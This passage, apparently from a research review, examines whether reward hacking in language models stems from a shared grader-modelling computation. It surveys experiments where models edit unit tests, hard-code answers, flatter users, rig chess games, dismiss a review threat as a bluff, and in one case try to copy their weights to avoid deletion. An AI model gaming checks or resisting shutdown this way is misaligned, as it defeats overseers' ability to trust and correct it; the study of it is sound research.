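The link would also earn rewards more often than any one patch. A patch for a particular test suite earns rewards only on tasks that use that suite, whereas a model that predicts what graders reward can gain on any task where its prediction is right. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover this strategy, because it scores well in many settings.

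However, other changes could make a model exploit many graders without any such link. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* suggests that reinforcement learning may make models more persistent, more inventive and more willing to try solutions that will probably fail. A model that keeps trying things until the tests pass will sometimes stumble on an exploit, so it would exploit more graders after training than before, even if it never predicted what any of them rewarded.

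### Why the description can fit anything

"Model the evaluator and satisfy it" also describes honest work. A student who gets full marks by learning chemistry satisfies the examiner, and so does one who gets them by stealing the exam paper. Because the description covers both, it can't explain what exploits have in common.

Any model, even one that only looks up memorised answers, can be described as maximising a score. If we define S as 1 for the response the model gives to a prompt and 0 for every other response, the model always maximises S, but only because we defined S from its behaviour. This description is informative about the network only if the expected score exists inside it as a separate quantity, and changing that quantity changes what the model does.

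Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition excludes fixed habits, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped.

Their definition doesn't separate models that pursue reward for its own sake from models that pursue it for a further purpose, such as avoiding changes to their goals. Both kinds would carry out the four steps while a grader was present. The second kind would need extra reasoning to decide when satisfying the grader was worthwhile, and might stop when it wasn't.

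### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking by changing models' beliefs and observing whether their behaviour changed accordingly. They fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that described what OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

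Most of the preferences concerned harmless coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. If a model switches to double quotes after learning that the grader rewards them, it might be pursuing reward, but it might also have inferred that users like double quotes. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials, when a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style.

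They therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader rewards double quotes while users prefer single quotes, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double),

where R is the share of programs in which the model mainly uses double quotes. If the shares were 70% and 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap. For averages across tasks, the researchers used log-odds instead of percentages, so that styles that were already very common or very rare wouldn't hide an effect.

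They first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps always favoured the party each version was trained to please. On the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers blame that version's weak training and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader.

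Next they tested four checkpoints from a stage of o3's reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities, before any safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law in turn, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. In every pairing with the grader, the gap in its favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main task sets but smaller and less certain on the other two.

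The method also worked on honesty. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For another copy, they swapped the preferences. They then gave both copies the task in which the model must promise not to use a tool:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
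|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, so it may already have assumed that graders reward finished tasks. On another task, in which the model faces pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

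Fixed habits can't easily explain these results. The same kind of information about a grader changed the model's quotation marks, error handling, promises and reports, so these behaviours depended partly on its beliefs about the grader. This comes close to a direct test of a shared computation. But Højmark and colleagues changed those beliefs by fine-tuning the whole model and didn't locate them in the network, so they can't tell whether one circuit, several circuits or general reasoning linked the beliefs to the behaviours.

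The experiment also shows that a general routine for satisfying the grader leaves out details such as whether the grader prefers single or double quotes. Each copy had to learn this residual detail from about 9,000 documents, even though a choice between two known styles takes only one bit to write down. If a grader has dozens of arbitrary preferences, the model must learn or discover every one of them, with or without the routine.

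### Models trained on one exploit

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the unit tests. The synthetic documents didn't mention this exploit. If the models had learned only to edit tests, that training should not have made them more sensitive to which style of loop a grader preferred.

On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour for this style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a model from a different developer. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b internalized the training more than Kimi did. In one set of tasks, however, the gaps for the Kimi models were small or negative, and very uncertain.

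Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. That conclusion is reasonable for gpt-oss-120b, which already had a 33-point gap for the training to enlarge. The effect was weak in Kimi, and most of what Kimi learned could still be the habit. The documents also described an OpenAI grader, and there is less reason to expect a model from another company to treat that grader as its own. Similar training may therefore produce a general link in one model and mostly a narrow exploit in another.

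These measurements have several limits. Fine-tuning on the documents produces a new model, which might differ from the original in unintended ways. Models didn't always use the implanted information in more complicated tasks, so a small gap may only mean that they failed to recall it. The o3 results come from a single training run. Above all, the grader in the documents was always an automatic code grader, so the experiments can't show whether the same link holds for human raters.

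### Hints labelled "reward", "score" and "grade"

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a simpler test on an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint and the released version of o3. The model receives an instruction to output one kind of number and a hint that a different kind, an odd number, would earn a reward. The gaming rate is the share of answers that are odd.

Across different wordings of the instruction, the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released model. To test whether it simply followed any conspicuous hint, the researchers renamed the field that contained the hint. During training, the model increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade" as well as "reward", but it didn't follow those labelled "cost", "loss" or "evaluation", which the researchers describe as negative terms.

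This rules out the simplest habit, obeying whatever the prompt puts in a special field. It is weaker evidence that the model represents the evaluator. A model that uses the words' meanings should ignore a number that would raise its cost or loss, but "evaluation" isn't obviously negative, and it names what the routine is supposed to track. The model may instead have learned to pursue a group of words with similar meanings. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by telling the model that odd numbers reduce its cost. If it tracks what the grader rewards, it should then give odd numbers despite the unfavourable label.

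Some variations are harder to explain by associations between words. When the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, the late checkpoint decoded it in its reasoning and then followed it. It also sometimes followed the hint after the researchers told it that doing so would be misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers want. When they added a warning that a human would review its reasoning if it violated the instruction, the gaming rate still didn't fall to zero. In some of these runs, the model reasoned that the threat was a bluff. It seemed to be predicting the behaviour of people who might check its work, although its reasoning was often too tangled to interpret with confidence.

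In the comments on the post, one critic argued that such an obvious exploit suggests the model was pursuing reward on the current task, because a model with hidden long-term aims would avoid exposing itself. One of the post's authors replied that nobody could tell, because training had so far put little pressure on the model to appear well-behaved, and a model with long-term aims might have had no reason to avoid taking the reward. Another reader asked why the released o3 followed the hint less often, and suggested that safety training had removed or masked the tendency. The author agreed that safety training had an effect but thought it had not completely undone the tendency.

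Masking would be easy to mistake for removal, because a model can give the answer developers want while still modelling the evaluator. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a choice between graders and users as a test. One decided to side with users, as developers wanted, because it expected graders to reward that.

### Do people and test files need separate predictors?

A model could have a real link between expected scores and behaviour but still use separate predictors for different graders. Something like a switch would select a predictor that reads code when the prompt contains tests, and one that predicts human judgements when a person will rate the reply. Both would pass an expected score to the same search. Training would have to build only one link and one search, but it would still have to build each predictor separately.

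The o3 results fit this arrangement but don't establish it. As training continued, the model increasingly favored the automatic grader's preferences. Its response to users' preferences, when they were set against those of OpenAI's leadership or European law, changed comparatively little. If training had strengthened a general drive to satisfy anyone who might judge the work, we might expect users to gain influence too. But if pleasing users earned no reward in this part of training, a model that correctly identified its grader would have had no reason to follow users' preferences.

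Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to depend on the setting. They suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb for satisfying users in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble those in its reinforcement learning. One network could then have both a habit of flattering users and a flexible procedure for passing test suites.

An extension of their method could test whether human raters and automatic graders share a link. Researchers could train a model to exploit unit tests, then use synthetic documents to teach it that the human raters who score its conversations reward formal language, while users prefer informal language. A second copy would learn the reverse. If training on unit tests made the model side more with both human raters and automatic graders, one link would probably serve both. If the model sided more only with automatic graders,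 the links would probably be separate. As a further check, researchers could compare the model's internal directions for awareness of each kind of grader.

### Predicting the evaluator or reporting the truth

A routine that models the evaluator also has to compete with honest work, which earns a high score from any accurate grader. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines a simple version of this competition, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose a plan by looking at the predicted video. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show that it is still there. The system must represent the tampering in some form to predict the false video.

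Developers could train an additional part of the network, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using easy cases where people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that might result. The direct translator looks up the system's estimate of where the diamond is and puts it into words. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. If the diamond is gone but the video shows it in place, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

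The human simulator is a version of "model the evaluator and satisfy it", and the direct translator corresponds to honest work. Both reporters give the same answers on easy cases, so they get the same loss and training doesn't directly favor either. Which one training produces may depend on which is simpler or easier to learn.

Christiano and colleagues don't claim that the simulator is always simpler. The translator can reuse what the system has already worked out about the vault and only has to convert the system's concepts into human ones, while the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning from the video. They think favouring reporters that compute their answers quickly gives the translator a meaningful advantage but doesn't solve the problem on its own. If the system's concepts are very unlike ours, the conversion could be long and complicated. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK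 prize results*, which reviews proposed solutions, considers cases where the simulator is much simpler and much faster than the translator.

Pretraining favours the simulator in a language model, because it mostly trains the model to predict what people would write. This advantage isn't decisive, since predicting text well also requires accurate knowledge of the world, which helps the model answer truthfully.

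Errors in the grading favour the simulator more clearly. Suppose that people label 10,000 yes-or-no answers and get 100 of them wrong. A simulator that predicts people perfectly matches every label, while a perfect translator also needs a list of the 100 exceptions, which takes about 800 bits. The simulator therefore gives the shorter full description of the labels unless it is at least 800 bits longer than the translator. This assumes that the errors follow from how people think. If they were random slips, the simulator couldn't predict them either, and if they all came from one simple misunderstanding, describing them would take far fewer than 800 bits.

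The vault has only one kind of evaluator, but a language model in training has many, and predicting them takes different routines, such as simulating a human to predict a person's taste or tracing tests to predict a test suite's verdict. If all the graders are mostly accurate, they share a tendency to reward good work, so honest ability could be the simplest routine that covers them all. Exploits would then be exceptions added to it, each for a particular grader's errors. A general routine for modelling evaluators becomes simpler than a list of exceptions when there are many such errors and the model can predict most of them from what it already knows about graders.

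## Does learning one exploit make unlike exploits more likely?

Training a model on one exploit often makes it use others, sometimes very different ones. In one experiment, training on coding exploits raised sycophancy by 22 percentage points, and training on sycophancy raised coding exploits by 24. The effect varies greatly between models. A shared computation would cause this transfer, but so would simpler changes, such as a weaker reluctance to cheat. Few experiments can distinguish these causes.

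### From disabling a check to hard-coding answers

The smallest generalization is from one coding exploit to another. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each once, to reach a target such as 57. The model can edit two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains the function that checks the answer. The model can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, by rewriting the check so that it always passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The researchers can check any answer against the original puzzle, so they can reliably tell exploits from solutions.

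Two of the models settled on different exploits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first learned to imitate about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which involved cheating, and then went through reinforcement learning. It exploited 96% of the puzzles, always by editing the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which went through reinforcement learning alone, exploited 61% of them, always by changing the target. Each model may have learned just one trick, or it may have learned a general routine but used the same trick every time, since either trick works on every puzzle.

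The researchers then tested three models, including the 7B model but not the 3B one, on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The models could see at most three of each problem's tests. Another AI model judged whether they had cheated on the answers that passed these visible tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. After both stages of training, the share of passing answers that involved cheating had risen from 0.04 to 0.41 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 0.03 to 0.38 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B, the share was 0.03 after the imitation stage and 0.17 after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, the final share was between 0.10 and 0.14 for all three models.

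The models learned in training to override a check, and on HumanEval they hard-coded answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had generalised a disposition to exploit rewards, not a particular technique. But the two exploits may be similar enough that a habit of replacing functions with convenient constants could explain both. The override replaces the body of the checking function with `return True`. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made almost the same edit in one HumanEval answer. Asked for a function that finds a number's largest divisor, it wrote `return 1`, which satisfied both visible tests, and added a comment about overriding the implementation to make the test pass.

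The HumanEval prompt also has the same opening instructions, two-file layout and answer format as the puzzle prompt, and it repeats the warning that the model will be rewarded only if the test passes. The models may have cheated partly because the task looked familiar. The experiment doesn't show how often they would hard-code answers for a user who asked for the same function in ordinary conversation.

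The measured rate counts only answers that pass, so it could also rise if the model solved fewer problems honestly, because the same number of exploits would make up a larger share. This can't explain most of the increase, though. For the share to go from 0.04 to 0.41 with no additional exploits, honest solutions would have to fall by about 94%.

Another experiment by Khalifa and colleagues helps to rule out general drift, meaning changes that any long training might cause. They repeated the reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same puzzles but reduced the reward whenever they detected an exploit. As they increased this penalty, the model cheated less on both sets of problems: its rate on HumanEval dropped from 0.38 to 0.15, and its rate on LeetCode, which had been 0.14, dropped to 0.03. About two-thirds of the rise on HumanEval therefore depended on how much reward exploits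 earned during training. The rise could still come from a new self-image as a cheat or from weaker restraint, because a model rarely rewarded for cheating would have less opportunity to develop either.

### Finding exploits when asked and using them unasked

A model may be able to exploit a grader without being inclined to. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, measures ability and inclination separately. The group wrote about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. To exploit one kind, the model only had to insert a particular string as a comment. In a much harder kind, the grader calculated the expected outputs from the same inputs it passed to the submitted code, so the code could change those inputs to ones with known answers.

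EleutherAI trained models to imitate 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%.

Training therefore improved Qwen's ability to find unfamiliar exploits without making it much more inclined to use them. A shared routine could exist in Qwen but remain inactive until someone asks for it. In GPT-OSS, the inclination carried over as well. The same set of exploits can evidently transfer much more in one model than in another, so an average across models would be misleading.

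The improvement in ability was also limited. Training mostly made the models more reliable at finding exploits they could already find when asked, with exceptions such as replacing a piece of functionality with a mock version. This fits the view that pretraining supplies most of the skill. The models may also have learned something specific to this set of problems. Every problem description contained a hint about the exploit, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message. A model that learned to look for such hints would do better on all 13 unfamiliar exploits, but that skill would not help with exploits such as flattery.

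EleutherAI used imitation because reinforcement learning had produced very little exploitation. Across many variations, the Qwen models learned exploits very slowly or not at all unless prompted to look for some. The group suspects that Qwen's tendency to exploit doesn't generalise well from one problem to another. If so, weak transfer may be one reason a model never learns to exploit widely.

### Between coding and conversation

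Transfer between coding and sycophancy is more relevant to whether there is a general routine, because the two share little on the surface. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* measured this transfer in both directions and also trained a model on padding. The starting rates come from Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023.

| Exploit used in training | Sycophancy rate | Code gaming rate |
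|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 4.2% |
| Code gaming | 58.7% | (trained directly) |
| Sycophancy | (trained directly) | 28.3% |
| Padding | 41.8% | 22.6% |
| All three | 68.9% | 59.7% |

The sycophancy test measures whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming means hard-coding outputs or manipulating the tests. Training on either sycophancy or code gaming made the other much more common, even though the reward never targeted it directly.

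Padding requires no representation of the grader, yet training on it raised code gaming by 18.4 points, about three-quarters of the 24.1-point rise from training on sycophancy. Most of the transfer to code gaming may therefore not depend on modelling the grader. Training on padding raised sycophancy by only 5.6 points, compared with 22.5 points from training on code gaming.

If we treat the effect of padding as the general effect of long reward training and subtract it, 16.9 points of transfer remain from code gaming to sycophancy and 5.7 points in the other direction. This correction is rough and might remove too much, because padding is itself an exploit and the model might have learned it by working out what the grader liked. A better comparison would be an equal amount of training on a reward with no flaw to exploit, but the paper doesn't report one.

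Drift could affect both measures. A model that has lost some of its knowledge might abandon correct answers more readily when a user objects, and one that has become worse at programming might hard-code outputs because its honest attempts fail. The training penalized moving too far from the original model, which limits this damage but doesn't prevent it.

The training was also unusual because it rewarded the model both for scoring well with a reward model and for evading a second network that was learning to detect its exploits. Fixed habits work badly against a detector that keeps changing, so this setup may encourage evaluator modelling more than ordinary training does. That makes the experiment a favourable test for a shared computation but a poor guide to how much transfer to expect in a commercial chatbot.

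The researchers report that transfer from code gaming sped up after code gaming itself had levelled off. This could happen if a general routine was slowly replacing a narrow habit. It could also happen if continued training could no longer improve results on the original task and changed the model in other ways. Sycophancy also rose far more after training on code gaming than after training on padding, which is puzzling because, according to their detector, sycophancy and padding were much more alike than either was to code gaming.

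Experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024 controlled better for drift. Researchers trained one copy on 500 answers in which the model had agreed with a user's opinion, and another on 500 unfiltered answers to the same kind of question. The first copy earned more undeserved reward than the second on most of the other tests, where the exploits were similar to sycophancy, such as telling people what they already believed about events they had not fully seen. It did not do so on a coding test that offered a choice between a good program and one that merely passed the listed test cases, one of which was incorrect.

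When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on four mostly conversational kinds of exploit, it chose the bad program 19 points more often. Its average exploit rate on four unfamiliar tests rose to 2.6 times the earlier level, although the rate rose by only 1 point on the test that involved hiding a complaint about the model from its user. The model also wrote more in its reasoning about what its users believed and how its answers would be scored. We would expect these results if the model had learned a general routine, but each test was a multiple-choice question that took little skill to exploit.

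### From stated scoring rules to rigged chess

Some experiments train models on harmless tricks and then test whether they manipulate their grader. Wang and colleagues report that in 2024 Denison and colleagues trained models in deliberately gameable environments, and the models then used new exploits in new environments. Wang and colleagues call this kind of result "portable proxy optimization". In their interpretation, the model no longer depends on one loophole and increasingly follows whichever evaluation signal is easiest to optimise.

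For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues put together 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of harmless task. In each one, a user asks for something, such as an email or a simple function, and says how they will score it, for example by counting polite phrases or running a few tests. The assistant gives a poor answer that scores well. They trained GPT-4.1 and three other models to imitate these answers, and trained comparison models on dialogues without exploits.

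The trained models scored higher than both the original and the comparison models on all but two evaluations. Some evaluations were close to the training examples, such as repeating a phrase that earned reward. Others required the model to influence the grading. The trained models preferred less knowledgeable graders, who were more likely to overlook a poor answer. When asked to write a reward function for themselves, they wrote one that gave the maximum score.

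Cheating at chess was the exploit least like the ones in training. The model played against a chess program through a command line, and to cheat it had to read the program's code, find a weakness and fake a victory in several steps. The model trained on harmless tricks tried to cheat in 94% of games, whether or not the prompt encouraged cheating. But when the researchers explicitly told it to cheat, it succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 27% before training.

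The model was more willing to exploit the game but no better at it, which looks more like a common trigger than a shared computation. However, the comparison model's success rate also fell, and Taylor and colleagues attribute this to the training format, in which every dialogue had a single exchange. The model had become worse at any task that takes several steps, which could have hidden a real improvement in finding exploits.

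The comparison models make drift an unlikely explanation for the general results. Similar prompts could explain some of the results on tasks closer to the training data, because the training dialogues always stated the scoring rule. A model might have learned to treat a stated rule as the user's real request. For example, a user who asks for a poem and says they will count the rhymes may well want a lot of rhymes. This explanation works less well for choosing an ignorant grader and for chess, where the model had to look for the weakness itself.

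GPT-4.1 also changed in ways that no grader had rewarded. It wrote about establishing a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands, and tried to copy its own weights to avoid deletion, even though the researchers had filtered harmful and dishonest content out of the training dialogues. A new self-image predicts this behaviour, whereas a routine for satisfying graders doesn't. If training taught the model that it was the kind of AI that cheats, it might also imitate other things such AIs do in stories and news reports.

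Training GPT-4.1 on coding tasks alone did not produce these broader changes. They appeared only when the training data covered a wide variety of exploits, including badly written poetry. The explanation that a model comes to see itself as a cheat may therefore be less convincing when the training exploits all come from programming, at least when models learn them by imitation.

### A different self-image, or less restraint

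Researchers can test the self-image explanation by keeping the exploit and changing what it implies about the model. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so exploits were the practical way to pass. In some runs, the prompt also said that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. They then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, such as blackmailing staff to stop a monitoring system or framing a colleague for misconduct.

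Without the extra line, misbehaviour increased as the models learned to exploit the tests. It did not increase in runs where the models never learned to exploit them, which is evidence against drift. With the extra line, the models learned the exploits but behaved about as well as models that had never learned any. The exploits were the same in both cases, so the broader misbehaviour must have depended on what cheating meant in context. Jose and Stastny note that a separate replication on other models found no measurable benefit from this kind of prompt, so the effect may not be reliable.

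They also tried to change the model's opinion of cheating in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. Afterwards, the model's answers were more favourable to hacking, even when challenged. Yet when it learned to exploit the tests, its misbehaviour scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. A model's stated opinions about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how cheating will affect it, and researchers can't test for a new self-image just by asking the model about itself.

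Misbehaviour such as blackmail isn't a reward exploit, and the experiment didn't test whether the extra line also prevents transfer between exploits. If it did, a shared computation would be a less likely cause of that transfer, because a routine for satisfying graders should be equally useful whether or not the prompt calls it acceptable. To test this, researchers would have to check that the model still used the trained exploit after they removed the line. In the puzzle experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, models cheated on nearly every puzzle when the prompt invited them to override the check, and on almost none when it didn't. In such a case, a lack of transfer to other exploits would mean very little, because even the original exploit didn't carry over to an ordinary prompt.

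Weakened restraint is a simpler explanation than a new self-image. Developers train chatbots not to deceive or cheat, and a chatbot may already know many exploits that this training suppresses. Learning one of them could weaken the suppression of the others. Similarly, people who get away with dodging fares may begin to shoplift, though they have learned nothing about how to do it. In the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, even training on honest and harmless answers made exploits more frequent in most settings. The researchers suggested that almost any further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and that the examples had also helped the model understand the format of the questions.

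If a model has lost restraint, it should use more exploits when they are useful but have no new reason to talk about ruling the world. A model without safety training should then show little transfer, because it has little restraint to lose. If the cause is instead a new self-image, the model should also show traits that people associate with cheats, even when those traits earn no reward. GPT-4.1's behaviour after training on *School of Reward Hacks* fits the self-image explanation better, while GPT-OSS's unprompted coding exploits could fit either.

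### Habits that spread without a model of the grader

Wide transfer can also come from a simple habit. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained small models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. When the researchers shuffled the options, one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, still chose A 99% of the time. On 50 questions about biology, logic and other subjects, it chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% for copies trained on shuffled answers.

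The model also faced a moral choice between honest work and something harmful. It picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when the researchers moved it to B, so it was choosing the letter A and had no preference for harm. Without the swap, the result could have looked like a mathematics exploit turning the model towards harm. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted the habit of choosing A, so it may be a weakness of small models. Even so, Mishra and colleagues show why a rise in a behaviour unlike the trained exploit isn't enough to establish what caused it.

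How far an exploit spreads can also depend on training that contains no exploits. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 copies of two small models, each on one behaviour under one system prompt, the instruction that sets up a conversation. The four behaviours included sycophancy, coding exploits and mentioning goblins. Some system prompts put the model in nearly the same internal state as no system prompt. The closer these two states were before training, the more widely the behaviour spread to other prompts. The correlation averaged 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

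Zhao and colleagues then changed this similarity on purpose. After the usual training on coding exploits, a model used them 18.5 points more often under the training prompt than under others. In another run, they first used ordinary web text to train the model to respond under a playful system prompt as it would with no prompt. The same exploit training then produced no gap. The web text contained nothing about cheating, so it can't have taught the model a routine that caused the wider spread. However, the result covers one exploit under several prompts and doesn't show that sycophancy would spread to coding in the same way.

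The general effects of reinforcement learning are harder to assess. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison on a test involving tools, in which DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. The survey calls this evidence suggestive. R1-Zero might have used more exploits because it had become more persistent, or because it had learned particular exploits during training that then transferred.

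### Controls that would separate the explanations

If the same procedure produced both flattery and hard-coded answers, rewarding it in coding would also make flattery in conversation more likely. How strongly such transfer indicates a shared procedure depends on how likely the transfer would be without one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that we initially think there is a 25% chance that unlike exploits share a computation. We expect to see transfer between them 90% of the time if they do, and 70% of the time if they don't, because transfer has other possible causes. Observing transfer multiplies the odds of a shared computation by 0.9/0.7, which raises its probability only from 25% to 30%. Finding no transfer would lower it to 10%. If better controls cut the chance of transfer from other causes from 70% to 10%, observing transfer would raise the probability from 25% to 75%.

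Each rival explanation calls for a different comparison:

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| New self-image | Teach the same exploit with a prompt that presents it as acceptable | The exploit survives without the prompt, but other exploits no longer increase |
| Weakened restraint | Train on forbidden behaviour that isn't an exploit, such as insulting users | Exploits increase by a similar amount |
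| Similar prompts | Change the layout of the test tasks and remove any mention of rewards | Most of the transfer disappears |
| General drift | Give equal training on the same tasks with the loopholes closed | Exploits increase by a similar amount |
| Fixed habit | State in the prompt that the grader now rewards the opposite | The model's behaviour stays the same |

Researchers have tried some of these comparisons separately, but not all of them on one pair of very different exploits. Code gaming and sycophancy would be a good pair, since the reported transfer between them is large and they share few surface features. The experiment would need several models, because EleutherAI's results differ so much between Qwen and GPT-OSS.

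To rule out a common trigger, researchers would still have to measure skill separately from willingness, even with these controls. They could train one model on coding exploits and a comparison model to solve the same problems honestly, then ask both to win the approval of a simulated user whose opinions they have to infer from clues. If the first model won approval more often, even with both trying equally hard, training on exploits would have improved a skill that also works on people. The researchers could then change the user's tastes halfway through the conversation. A model that had only learned to praise and agree would keep doing so, while one that predicted this user's reactions would adapt.

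## Do unlike exploits have a common signature inside the model?

Researchers can often tell exploits from honest answers by reading a model's internal activations, and the same measurement sometimes works for many kinds of exploit. But these activations may only reflect that an answer looks odd or that a task is going badly, and play no part in working out the exploit. The best causal evidence concerns an internal state that builds up as a model's attempts fail. Weakening this state made three models cheat less on at least one task each, but the state looks like a common trigger and has no obvious connection to flattery or padding.

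### Directions, probes and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, and we can treat such a list as a point in a space with many dimensions. To find the direction for a property, researchers usually subtract averages, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for sycophancy, using pairs of texts that differ in that property and in little else:

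d = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations with and without the property. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, exploits average (5, 3), and honest answers average (1, 0). Subtracting the honest average from the exploit average gives the direction (4, 3), and dividing that by its length, 5, gives u = (0.8, 0.6). To score a new activation, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in u and add the results. An activation of (3, 4) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8, which is closer to the exploit average of 5.8 than to the honest average of 0.8.

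A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. It can use any combination of activations that predicts the label, so it is often more accurate than a difference of averages, but it may also rely on irrelevant features.

The usual measure of a detector is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen exploit higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A detector with an AUC of 0.75 ranks three out of four such pairs correctly, while random guessing would give 0.5.

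A direction can have a high AUC without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations while the model is writing. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, which gives h + αu, and a negative α subtracts it. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction, which gives h − (h·u)u. In the example, ablation turns (3, 4) into (−0.84, 1.12), which scores zero. If subtracting or ablating the direction makes exploits rarer, the direction probably contributes to them, provided that a random direction has no such effect and the model can still do honest work.

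### One axis for 33 ways of cheating

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one measurement could recognise cheating methods that were not used to build it. The test used 100 pairs of answers from *School of Reward Hacks*, where one answer in each pair games the user's stated scoring rule and the other does the task. The pairs cover 33 methods, including keyword stuffing, padded lists, invented citations and remarks addressed to the judge. In one pair, an explanation of photosynthesis ends by claiming that it deserves a high clarity score.

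The researchers fed the finished answers to three models as if the models had written them, and computed the average difference in activations at the end of each answer. They then estimated which words this difference made each model more likely to produce. The words included "ironically" and "bizarre" for Gemma 4, "joke" and "fake" for Magistral, and "grotesque" and "supposedly" for Qwen3.5. They built an axis from only the fifteen highest-ranking words and scored answers by their position along it.

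| Model | AUC on unseen answers | AUC on unseen methods | AUC of length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Magistral | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.59 |

To test the axis on unseen exploit methods, the researchers left out every pair that used one method, rebuilt the axis from the rest, and scored the omitted pairs. The high scores show that many exploits leave a similar trace in a model that reads the results, and that length explains little of the similarity.

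But the models only processed answers that somebody else had supplied, so the experiment can't show how a model would produce answers that cheat. Braun and colleagues conclude that the axis measures absurdity or pretence rather than an intention to cheat. The axis worked best on remarks to the judge, piled-up adjectives and strings of jargon, and worst on plausible invented citations and excessive politeness, which read like ordinary text. Excessive politeness is probably the method most similar to flattery, so the common signature is weakest near one of the exploits that a general routine would have to explain.

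The researchers didn't steer the models along this axis, and the result would be hard to interpret if they had. A model that wrote fewer absurd answers would also write fewer absurd exploits, even if it were no less inclined to exploit its grader. A better control would be to score honest answers that are equally strange, such as parodies the user asked for. If parodies scored as high as exploits, the axis would be measuring style.

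### A "shortcut" direction from outside programming

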